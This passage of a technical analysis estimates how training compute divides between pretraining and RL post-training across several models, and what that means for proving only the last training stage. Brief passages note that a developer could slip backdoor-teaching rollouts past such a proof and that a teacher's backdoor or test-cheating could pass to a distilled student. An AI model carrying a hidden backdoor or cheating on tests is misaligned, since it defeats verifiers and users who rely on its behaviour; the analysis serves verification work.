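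The company disclosed that RL ran on 2,048 GPUs for nine days, or about 442,000 GPU-hours, and that pretraining took under three days. It did not disclose how many GPUs pretraining used. Lambert assumes about 1,500, which gives at most 108,000 GPU-hours and a ratio of about 4 between RL and pretraining compute. $S$ would then be 1.25, or 1.5 to 2.1 after the correction.

The value of $r$ depends heavily on the assumed number of pretraining GPUs. If Thinking Machines had pretrained on the same 2,048 GPUs that it used for RL, $r$ would be 3. If it had used 6,144 GPUs, as many as Reflection used for Beam, $r$ would be 1.

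The figure of 108,000 GPU-hours looks low given how little pretraining it allows. By the $6ND$ rule, Reflection's GPUs each performed about $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per hour while pretraining Beam. At that rate, 108,000 GPU-hours would train Inkling 2 Small, which has 17 billion active parameters, on only 1.1 trillion tokens. Even three times that rate would allow only 3.2 trillion, whereas the first Inkling was trained on 45 trillion. Either Thinking Machines has learned to pretrain on far less data, or its hardware did far more arithmetic per hour, or the company used more GPUs than Lambert assumed.

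If the model saw 10 trillion tokens, pretraining at Beam's rate would have taken about a million GPU-hours, making $r$ 0.44 in GPU-hours and $S$ 3.3. At three times Beam's rate, $r$ would be 1.3 and $S$ about 1.8. The ratio of 4 is therefore better treated as a possible value near the top of a wide range than as a measurement. The saving is modest anywhere in that range, so the ratio is useful despite its uncertainty.

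### The disclosures side by side

The table gives each ratio in GPU-hours, or as the developer stated it, and then in FLOP. The FLOP ratios for Olmo 3 and Inkling come from token counts, assuming 72,000 tokens per rollout for Inkling. The other FLOP ratios come from applying the two correction factors. For Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 1.5, applying them assumes that the developer was comparing GPU-hours.

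| Model | Date | Basis | $r$ as disclosed | $S$ | $r$ in FLOP | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | GPU-hours for every stage | 0.002 | 530 | 0.0004–0.0009 | 1,100–2,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1, own run only | Jan 2025 | GPUs and hours | 0.015 | 66 | 0.003–0.008 | 130–300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | GPUs and hours | 0.053 | 20 | 0.012–0.027 | 38–86 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | Comparison without amounts | about 1 | 2 | 0.22–0.5 | 3–5.5 |
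| Olmo 3 (32 billion) | Nov 2025 | GPU-hours and tokens | 0.09 | 12 | 0.004 | 240 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Lower limit, in "cost" | above 0.1 | below 11 | above 0.022–0.05 | below 21–46 |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | Comparison without amounts | above 1 | below 2 | above 0.22–0.5 | below 3–5.5 |
| Inkling | Jul 2026 | Tokens and number of rollouts | none | none | about 0.06 | about 17 |
| Beam | Oct 2026 | GPUs and days | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5–1.1 | 1.9–3.1 |
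| Inkling 2 Small | Nov 2026 | GPUs and days, partly estimated | about 4 | 1.25 | 0.9–2.0 | 1.5–2.1 |

The ratios do not rise steadily over time, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its saving factor. Olmo 3 came out after Grok 4, but its RL was tiny by comparison. Inkling and Beam came out within three months of each other, yet their values of $r$ in FLOP differ by a factor of roughly ten. The developer's budget and purpose matter more. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit that publishes its methods for other researchers, while Reflection was building a product that has to finish long tasks in few tokens.

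DeepSeek is the only developer with three models in the table, and the share rose with each one, from 0.2 percent for V3 to between 1.5 and 5 percent for R1 and more than 10 percent for V3.2. Comparing these models is cleaner than comparing models from different companies because the three have a common lineage.

Beam and Inkling 2 Small have similarly low saving factors, but proving Beam's last stages would take far more compute, because its RL used about sixteen times as many GPU-hours as Inkling 2 Small's. Inkling 2 Small's saving factor is low mostly because its pretraining run was short, while Beam's is low because it used so much RL. If Lambert's estimate of Inkling 2 Small's pretraining is right, proving all of that model's training would take less than a tenth as much compute as proving Beam's RL alone, assuming equal utilization and prover overhead.

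### How far to trust these figures

Statements like Cursor's or xAI's give at most the order of magnitude. "Compute" may mean FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, and that choice alone moves $S$ from 2 to as much as 5.5. The comparison may also include experiments on one side and only a final run on the other. For Olmo 3, counting everything outside pretraining more than triples the ratio. DeepSeek reported its preparatory work for R1 on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, but did not add it to the hours of the final runs.

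Even a precise count of GPU-hours can include work other than training. Thinking Machines used language models as graders for both generations of Inkling. For the first generation, one grader checked every factual claim in an answer by searching the web. The company does not say whether the graders ran on the 2,048 GPUs it reports for Inkling 2 Small. If they did, the RL hours include other models' computation; otherwise, the RL stage used more hardware than reported.

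Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that RL at frontier labs "sneakily consumes far more compute than smaller-scale runs show". His reasons include graders and longer rollouts, which fill the GPUs' memory. He also cites OpenAI, which in August 2026 put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors. A proof of how the weights changed would not have to cover a monitor that doesn't affect training. If a developer's RL hours include such a monitor, the ratio may be up to 20 percent too high for estimating how much compute a proof must cover.

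Lambert's other evidence comes from Microsoft, which published the durations of a million rollouts from a single day of a production run. The median ranged from 2 minutes for instruction following to 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. The median rollout in Beam's training finished in about 12 minutes. Microsoft's chart makes it plausible that some developers now run more RL than any public GPU count shows. But it can't be used to calculate the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, because it doesn't give the number of GPUs or any data on pretraining. Durations are also only a rough guide to token counts, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for its tools. At 100 tokens per second, 93 minutes of uninterrupted generation would yield about 560,000 tokens.

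The leading closed labs publish even less that bears on $r$. The same talk reproduces a chart that OpenAI released in September 2024 with its reasoning model o1. It shows that more RL raised the model's score on a mathematics contest, but the training-compute axis has no numbers, so readers cannot tell how much RL OpenAI used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish GPU-hours or FLOP for the separate training stages of their best models.

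Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose the compute used to train it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) covers a smaller sibling of Inkling. It specifies the model's 42 layers, the number formats it supports and the GPUs needed to run it, but not which GPUs were used to train it or for how long.

Companies also disclose the figures that suit them. In 2022, OpenAI cited its low post-training compute to argue that teaching existing models to follow instructions was a good investment. Reflection describes Beam's RL run as one of the largest by any open-weight lab, and the run's size supports the company's claim that Beam does more with fewer tokens. A developer with an unremarkable ratio has little reason to publish it. The table may therefore overrepresent extreme cases, and an average of its rows would be an unreliable estimate of the typical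 value for 2026.

The entries that give hardware and durations deserve the most weight because a reader can recompute them, compare them with token counts and notice inconsistencies, as with the pretraining of Inkling 2 Small. On that evidence, for at least one large developer, Reflection, proving only post-training now saves a factor of about two or three. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 are consistent with this but add little independent support.

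None of these figures comes with a proof. A developer that proved its post-training would have to disclose some of the missing information, because the verifier must know the declared procedure, including the number and size of its update steps. The developer could still keep its pretraining compute secret, since a stage-wise proof takes the base model as given.

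## What current training recipes count as the last stage

To prove only the last stage, a developer must decide where that stage begins and which of its computations the proof covers. For InstructGPT, these choices made little difference to the saving, because everything after pretraining took little compute. In current recipes, they can change $r$ greatly for the same training run. For example, starting the proof before DeepSeek-V3's long-text stage instead of after it lowered $S$ from 530 to 22.

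### Rollouts and updates

The $8ND$ rule for RL combines $2N$ FLOP for generating a token with $6N$ for training on it. Developers discard some rollouts, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on RL for hard problems, counts sampled and trained tokens separately. If a developer trains once on a fraction $f$ of the generated tokens, the updates make up a share

$$q = \frac{6f}{2 + 6f}$$

of RL compute. A developer that proves only the updates, and leaves the rollouts out of the proof, replaces $r$ with $qr$ in the formula for the saving. If RL took as many FLOP as pretraining, a proof that covers all of the RL has an $S$ of 2. Proving only the updates raises it:

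| Generated tokens trained on | Updates' share of RL compute | $S$ for updates only, at $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 43% | 3.3 |
| 4% | 11% | 10 |

The last row is an RL run for an agent in *Divergent Paths* (2026), where generation took 89 percent of the FLOP and updates took 11 percent. One reason generation took so much is that an agent reads a lot of text, such as the output of its tools, which counts toward generation. The other is that many RL methods generate a group of rollouts for each prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so the run drops the group after generating it.

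According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate Beam's rollouts for every GPU that updated the weights. So only 1.1 to 1.4 million of the 7.1 million GPU-hours of RL went to updates. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash and tests it on 8-billion-parameter models, uses a one-to-one ratio by default.

This split lets us check the rough estimate of 72,000 tokens per rollout. If Reflection trained once on all those tokens, the updates took 0.3 times as many FLOP as pretraining, or just under a million GPU-hours at its pretraining utilization. The estimate is plausible if the GPUs that updated the weights ran at 70 to 90 percent of that utilization. Proving only the updates would give an $S$ of about 4.3, compared with 3.5 for proving all of the RL.

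Published FLOP counts for RL differ in which computations they include. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts $6N$ per token and nothing for generation. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts $10N$ with a reference model, or $12N$ if the training system also makes a separate pass to recompute how likely each token was under the weights that generated it. The value of $r$ can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same rollouts. A proof of the updates must cover both the reference model's pass and the recomputation, because both affect the gradient. That means proving $10N$ of the $12N$ per token, or 83 percent.

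### What a proof of the updates leaves open

A proof of the updates alone treats the rollouts and their rewards as given data. It establishes that the declared update rule, applied to committed token sequences and committed scores, led from one set of weights to the next. Three things remain unproved:

- that the model generated those sequences
- that the declared grader produced those scores
- that the developer did not choose which rollouts to discard in order to steer the model.

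A developer could hand-write rollouts that teach the model a backdoor, give each a reward of 1, and still produce a valid proof.

How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. A rightsholder checking whether the developer trained on a particular book in this stage may need no further proof, because the committed data include every text used to compute a gradient. A regulator checking which behavior the developer rewarded also needs proof of the rewards.

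Proving the rollouts that produced the training tokens does not always require proving another $2N$ operations per token. When a developer makes a single update with the same weights that generated the batch, the forward pass of that update already computes the probability of every token. The prover would then mainly have to prove that the model drew its tokens from those probabilities using committed random numbers.

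This shortcut fails for discarded rollouts, which never go through an update. It also fails in asynchronous systems like Reflection's, where slightly older weights may have generated part of a rollout. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Xiaomi drops tokens for which the two probabilities differ widely, according to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). A proof would have to specify which of the two calculations it certifies.

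### Mid-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, more selective dataset that includes worked-out reasoning. Lambert notes that this stage overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning, and thinks it is unclear whether a "true base model" with hardly any ability to reason step by step still exists.

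Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens in three stages, all of which it counts as pretraining. The first 22 trillion tokens were for general pretraining. The next 4 trillion were for mid-training, with more code and about 5 percent synthetic reasoning data, and the last trillion was used to train the model to handle longer texts.

The table shows how the saving changes if the proof starts earlier. The illustrative figures are based on post-training taking 10 percent as much compute as all 27 trillion tokens before it, with each of those tokens taking the same amount of compute.

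| The proof starts after | $r$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 27 trillion tokens | 0.10 | 11 |
| 26 trillion tokens | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 22 trillion tokens | 0.35 | 3.9 |

Including mid-training and the long-text stage would limit $S$ to 5.4 even if Xiaomi had done no post-training at all.

There are good reasons to include mid-training. Five percent of 4 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning, over ten times as many as the Allen Institute trained on in the whole RL stage of Olmo 3. DeepSeek added records of agents at work to the mid-training data of its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and Reflection's mid-training data for Beam covered software engineering and command-line use. A proof that starts after mid-training leaves unproven some of the training that made these models useful as agents.

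*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that developers feed rollouts from previous RL runs back into mid-training. If a developer then commits to the resulting model as its base model, the proof covers neither the old RL runs nor the training on their rollouts.

Developers could also move RL itself earlier. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of grade-school math problems solved on the first attempt from about 2 to about 18 percent. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well on these problems as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

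The evidence is limited to one small model and to mathematics. With checkpoints from before 10 billion tokens, some runs didn't improve the model at all, and on competition problems RL alone never caught up. But if a developer started mixing RL into pretraining after a fifth of the data, a proof of everything from the first RL update onward would have to include the other four fifths of pretraining, so $S$ would be at most 1.25.

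### Distillation from several teachers

Much of a developer's RL may go into models that it never releases. This happens in multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a recipe Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash. The company first fine-tuned the base model on a broad set of examples. It then trained several specialists, or teachers, from that checkpoint, most of them with separate RL runs for areas such as mathematics, coding and search. Finally, it trained a single student to combine the teachers' skills.

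The student starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the teachers and generates its own rollouts. The training system passes each rollout to the teacher for that subject, which assigns a probability to every token $y_t$. In the simplest version, the training signal for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the probability that each model gives the token in its context. The signal is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and the update then makes that token more likely. Ordinary RL, by contrast, usually has a single reward for the whole rollout.

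If the teacher and the student are the same size, a token takes $2N$ FLOP to generate, $2N$ for the teacher to score and $6N$ to train on. Adding teachers does not change this if each rollout goes to only one of them, as with the twelve teachers in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

 

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in three subjects (mathematics, instruction following and software engineering). On a scale where 0 is the student's level before distillation and 1 is the teachers' level, the distilled student scored 0.94, and a model trained with RL on all three subjects at once scored 0.88. The student reached its teachers' level with about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while the RL model needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject to come close.

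Going by these numbers, a proof of the student's stage might cover little of the training. If each teacher needed as many samples as mixed RL did, and all rollouts were equally long, the student's stage would take about 17 percent of the combined compute for teachers and student. If this combined compute is half of pretraining compute, proving the whole run, including the teachers, would take 3 times as much work as proving the teachers and the student, but about 17 times as much as proving only the student's stage.

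The larger saving comes from leaving out the teachers' RL. As with R1-Zero and R1, the student's training does not start from the teachers' weights, so a proof of it needs only commitments to the finished teachers and their scores. But distillation is meant to pass on what the teachers learned. MiMo-V2-Flash went from 67.8 to 73.4 percent on a software engineering test, close to its teacher's 74.2. If a teacher had learned a backdoor or a way to cheat on tests, the student could learn it too, and the proof would still be valid.

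A verifier who wants the proof to cover the teachers' training may have to start even earlier. Xiaomi used its own specialized models to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and describes a cycle in which a distilled student goes through RL again and becomes a teacher for the next generation.

The recipe spread quickly in 2026. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage of its previous model with distillation from more than ten teachers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model with four teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as related cases, and Lambert adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models.

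Reflection also merged several experts into Beam by on-policy distillation, and its large RL run trained one of them, the "agentic expert". If the merged model started from that expert's weights, a proof of Beam has to cover the RL run. If it started from an earlier checkpoint, as Xiaomi's student did, the proof could leave out most of the 7.1 million GPU-hours, and the $S$ of 1.5 calculated from them would be far too low.

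### Ordinary software in the training loop

To train an agent to program, developers give each rollout a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model can edit files, run commands and have its work tested. The GPU figures don't include this computing. Marshall reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes for Beam, including those for evaluations and experiments, and used 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters at the peak.

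*Sandman* (2026) describes a service for production RL whose sandboxes typically have two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory each. At that size, Reflection's peak capacity would have been enough for about 440,000 sandboxes at once. DeepSeek reports hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes in a single cluster.

Proof systems for training exploit the regularity of neural networks, which repeat a few operations in a fixed order. Ordinary software branches, reads files and starts other programs, so a prover would have to handle its instructions much closer to one by one. A 12-minute rollout on two virtual processors, at an assumed 3 billion cycles per second, allows up to about 4 trillion cycles. The processors are idle for much of that time while the model generates text, but even 1 percent would be about 40 billion cycles per rollout. Pretraining runs no such software during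 its update steps, so covering the sandboxes would add proving work only to the last stage and lower $S$.

A developer could instead commit to a log of each sandbox and let an auditor rerun a random sample. DeepSeek's system already records every command with its result and can reproduce a past session from this record. These checks take far less computation than a proof, but the auditor sees the sampled tasks, and a small amount of tampering could go unnoticed. Search tasks are harder to rerun because web pages change.

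Language models also do some of the grading. In DeepSeek's RL for tasks without a simple automatic check, the model being trained also judges the rollouts against a list of criteria. This grading runs on GPUs and uses the same operations as other text generation, but the $8ND$ rule leaves it out. A proof that covers the rewards would have to include it.

### Reusing one base model

The best argument for proving the stages separately is that several models can share a base model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. Such a developer could prove the pretraining once, then prove only the post-training of each new model. The verifier only has to check that the commitment at the end of the first proof matches the one at the start of the second.

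Let $P$ be the cost of proving pretraining and $n$ the number of models built on the same base. If a FLOP costs the same to prove in every stage, the options cost

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{proving every run from the start:} &\quad n(1 + r)P \\
\text{proving the base model once:} &\quad (1 + nr)P \\
\text{leaving out the base model:} &\quad nrP.
\end{aligned}$$

For ten models, this gives:

| $r$ | Every run from the start | Base model once | Base model left out |
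|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1P | 1.1P | 0.1P |
| 0.1 | 11P | 2P | 1P |
| 1 | 20P | 11P | 10P |

At $r = 1$, proving the base once saves 9P of the original 20P. Omitting pretraining from the proof saves only one more P, or 9 percent of the remaining 11P, and the verifier learns nothing about how the developer pretrained any of the ten models. At $r = 0.01$, omitting it reduces the remaining compute to be proved by a further factor of 11. The case for omitting pretraining therefore weakens as RL grows, provided the developer reuses its base models.

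Developers may replace their base models more often, which can reduce the benefit. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. With two models per base and $r = 1$, the three options come to 4P, 3P and 2P. Developers may also repeat mid-training for each model to add new data, which can reduce the benefit too. With Xiaomi's token counts, the shared part would end at 22 trillion tokens, and each model would need proof of another 5 trillion. For ten models, these additional proofs would take about 2.3 times as much work as proving the shared part.

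The same calculation applies to distillation, where all the teachers and the student start from one fine-tuned checkpoint that needs only one proof. If the developer of an open-weight model published a proof of its pretraining, every company that fine-tuned the model could also refer to that proof without having to prove the pretraining again. A developer could publish the proof of post-training when it releases a model and add the proof of the base model later, as long as it committed to the base weights at the start.

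## What outside analysts estimate

The leading labs publish little about their best models, so outside analysts estimate how compute divides between the stages from company remarks, better-documented models and financial filings. Some estimates cover the training of a single model, as the formula for $S$ requires, but the most striking ones cover everything a company does with its chips.

Analysts often give shares of a total instead of ratios. If $s$ is post-training's share of the FLOP in a model's final run, and a FLOP costs the same to prove in every stage, then $r = s/(1-s)$ and the formula shortens to

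$$S = \frac{1}{s}.$$

A share of 10 percent gives a tenfold saving, and a share of 50 percent a twofold one.

### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* tried to estimate the RL compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, for which OpenAI had published no amounts. An OpenAI chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, against training compute shows the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1.

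The type of compute is not specified on the chart, but Epoch concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it solved about a quarter of the problems. A model could hardly have done that with so little compute for all of its training.

That gave Epoch a ratio between two models but no absolute amount, so it looked for comparable models with published details:

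| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | below 0.01% | above 10,000 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.4% | 270 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 20% | 6 |

Epoch estimated the figure for Phi-4-reasoning by counting rollouts. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Epoch read an average rollout length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph, which gives a total of about 460 million tokens. For Nemotron, Epoch started from Nvidia's figure of 140,000 GPU-hours and assumed 30 percent utilization, which is probably too high for RL. At 12.5 percent, the midpoint of Epoch's later range, $S$ would be about 640.

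Both models were first trained on reasoning generated by other models, so Epoch doubted that they revealed much about o1 or o3. It gave more weight to R1, which scored about as well as o1. The estimate for R1 assumed 2 trillion generated tokens and a cost of about $1 million.

Epoch's last piece of evidence was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. DeepSeek-V3 had cost about 6 million dollars for $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and at that rate Epoch converted hundreds of millions of dollars to roughly $10^{26}$ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the time. It concluded that o1, and most likely o3, had used less RL compute than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but probably not many orders of magnitude less.

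OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, and Epoch considered what would happen if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months. The total compute of the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. RL compute would catch up with that total "perhaps within a year", and after that could grow no faster than the total.

If RL starts at $C_0$ FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, and the largest runs start at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the two meet after $t$ years, where

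$$C_0 \cdot 10^{3t} = 10^{26} \cdot 4^{t}, \qquad t = \frac{26 - \log_{10} C_0}{3 - \log_{10} 4}.$$

Using Epoch's estimate of $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for R1, that takes 11 months. It takes only six months if o1 used as much compute as R1 and o3 used ten times more.

### How the forecast has held up

The estimate for R1 was much too high. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 and R1-Zero together took 142,000 GPU-hours. Running at full 16-bit speed without idling, those GPUs could have performed at most $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Generating in 8-bit numbers raises that ceiling, but RL systems run far below it. At 12.5 percent utilization, R1's own run comes to about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a thirtieth of the estimate. With that starting value, the formula gives 19 months, which moves the meeting point from April to about December 2026.

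It is hard to establish whether RL has reached the size of the largest training runs. The best candidate is Grok 4, for which xAI claimed equal amounts of RL and pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around 500 million dollars. If xAI's claim is right and refers to cost, about 250 million of that went to RL, and the forecast came true within two months.

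Reflection's Beam gives a slower picture. Its RL took between half and slightly more than all of the FLOP of its own pretraining, or about 2 to 4 times $10^{24}$. That is still at least 25 times below the $10^{26}$ that Epoch took as the frontier in 2025. Compared with R1's own run, and with the same utilization correction for both, RL compute grew about 150-fold in 21 months. That is a tenfold increase every ten months, not every three to five. (DeepSeek and Reflection are different companies with different budgets, so this is a rough measure of the trend.)

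Beam shows that RL compute can catch up with a model's own pretraining long before it catches up with the largest runs in the industry. Epoch's forecast concerned those largest runs, while $S$ depends on the model's own pretraining. A developer with a modest base model can therefore lose most of the saving while using far less total compute than the largest runs. As a forecast of when RL would catch up with a model's own pretraining, Epoch's was about right for the developers that invested most in RL, and several months early judged by Beam. It was wrong for the field as a whole, since Inkling came out in July 2026 with an $r$ of perhaps 0.06.

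TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) attributes the forecast to the Epoch analyst Josh You but recast it as a prediction that progress will slow. Epoch wrote only that progress "may" slow once compute growth did, and that better data or algorithms could keep it going. Epoch also listed reasons why RL might never reach that point, such as a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of the experiments needed to find which problems and rewards work.

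### Smaller pretraining runs raise the ratio too

Four months later, Epoch AI offered an explanation for why OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although every earlier generation had used more than the one before. Epoch AI wrote that until about September 2024, most language models had used 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while requiring far less extra compute.

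If pretraining uses 100 times as much compute as post-training, tripling the compute for post-training raises the total for the final run by 2 percent, compared with 198 percent for tripling pretraining.

Epoch estimated that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, though it called the number rough and dependent on the benchmark. Its illustration is useful here because it holds post-training fixed:

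| Approach | Pretraining | Post-training | $r$ (dollars) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older techniques | 200 million dollars | 2 million dollars | 0.01 | 101 |
| Reasoning techniques | 20 million dollars | 2 million dollars | 0.1 | 11 |

Nine tenths of the saving disappear here although the developer does no additional RL.

The same reasoning suggests where the ratio might settle. Suppose that tripling the compute for either stage improves a model equally, whatever the current amounts. A developer with a fixed budget then does best by splitting it evenly, because in any other split, moving a dollar to the smaller stage raises that stage's spending by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. With an even split, $r$ is 1 and $S$ is 2. If tripling post-training compute were twice as useful as tripling pretraining compute, the best split would be two to one in favor of post-training,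 and $S$ would be 1.5. Real returns are unlikely to stay this constant, but the argument explains why $r$ could rise so quickly from 0.01 and why the incentive to shift spending to post-training weakens as $r$ nears 1.

Epoch wrote that the growth of post-training could not continue for "much more than a year", since tripling it would soon nearly triple the whole budget. In May 2025 it had expected convergence within about a year, so by September the expected date had slipped by several months. Epoch gave no ratio for GPT-5, and the dollar figures are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI spent on it.

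### SemiAnalysis's shares for Anthropic and OpenAI

The most dramatic numbers come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in a chart that Lambert reproduces. It shows how Anthropic and OpenAI, taken together, divide their compute:

| Workload | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and RL | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else | 28% | 38% |

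The last row is calculated by subtraction and is presumably mostly inference, which means running finished models for users. Lambert took the chart from OfficeChai, a news site, and notes that the later quarters are estimates. His slide gives no method or error range. SemiAnalysis sells a forecasting service, the *Tokenomics Model*, that estimates computing capacity from the hardware up and splits future demand into inference and training. The shares may come from it, but nothing on the slide confirms that.

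In an August interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put inference at about 40 percent of the labs' compute (Patel 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). This is close to the 38 percent in the chart, but it is hardly an independent check.

The chart covers everything the two companies run, while $S$ compares the stages of one model's final run, so $S$ can't be calculated by dividing 55 by 7. That would give a ratio of 7.9 and an $S$ of 1.13, which would make leaving out pretraining almost pointless.

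Much of a company's post-training compute goes to experiments, failed runs, teacher models and models that are never released. A proof of the released weights covers none of this, except perhaps the teacher models. Reusing a base model also makes the company-wide ratio of post-training to pretraining compute higher than the ratio for each product. Suppose a company pretrains one base model and builds four products on it, each with post-training that takes half as much compute as the pretraining. The company-wide ratio is 2, which would suggest an $S$ of 1.5, but for each product $r$ is 0.5 and $S$ is 3.

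Quarterly figures also have a timing problem, because a company may pretrain a model in the spring and post-train it in the autumn. The chart's "compute" probably means capacity or GPU time, and RL looks larger by those measures than it does in FLOP.

The first column can be used to estimate the size of the error. For early 2024 the chart gives 5 to 67, a ratio of 0.075 and an apparent $S$ of 14. Epoch's rule of thumb for models of that period was 1 to 100, which gives an $S$ of 101. So the company-wide ratio was about seven times the typical ratio for one model. If the same factor applied in late 2026, a company-wide ratio of 7.9 would correspond to an $r$ of about 1 and an $S$ of about 2, close to the values for Beam. But there is no particular reason for the factor to stay constant, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

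### Final runs take a small part of research compute

Epoch has measured the gap between a company's research and its final runs more directly. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | 141 million dollars | 22.6% |
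| Z.ai | 216 million dollars | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over four quarters with the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development before releasing it. They estimated the FLOP of each final run, including pretraining and post-training, and converted them into dollars, assuming a GPU price of $1.50 to $3 an hour and their ranges for utilization. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs.

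MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost has a 90 percent interval of 5 to 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes what MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

The figure for OpenAI is less direct. According to Epoch's analysis of GPT-5, it relies on press reports of 3 billion dollars for training and 1 billion for "research compute amortization", a yearly charge for hardware bought earlier. Epoch assumed that OpenAI spreads such costs over two years, so the yearly charge of 1 billion implies a total cost of 2 billion. If OpenAI spreads them over four years, that cost would be 4 billion, and final runs would make up about 7 percent of the total.

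These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments involve more waiting and more failed jobs, so they perform less arithmetic per dollar, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

Combining the three shares with SemiAnalysis's chart narrows $S$ very little. In the chart, pretraining and post-training make up 62 percent of the two companies' compute in late 2026. If those two categories cover all research compute and 9.6 percent of it goes to final runs, the final runs take about 6 percent of the companies' compute. That is less than the 7 percent for pretraining, so the final runs could be almost entirely pretraining or almost entirely post-training. If pretraining took 5 of those 6 percentage points, $r$ would be about 0.2 and $S$ about 6, but if it took only 1, $r$ would be 5 and $S$ 1.2.

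A higher share for final runs narrows the range, because pretraining cannot supply more than 7 points:

| Final runs' share of research compute | Final runs, in points of total compute | Smallest possible $r$ | Largest possible $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (as at OpenAI) | 6.0 | near 0 | no useful limit |
| 12.3% (as at Z.ai) | 7.6 | 0.09 | 12 |
| 22.6% (as at MiniMax) | 14.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Even these limits rest on the unrealistic assumption that nearly all pretraining compute goes to final runs. But nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how either company divides its experiments between pretraining and post-training.

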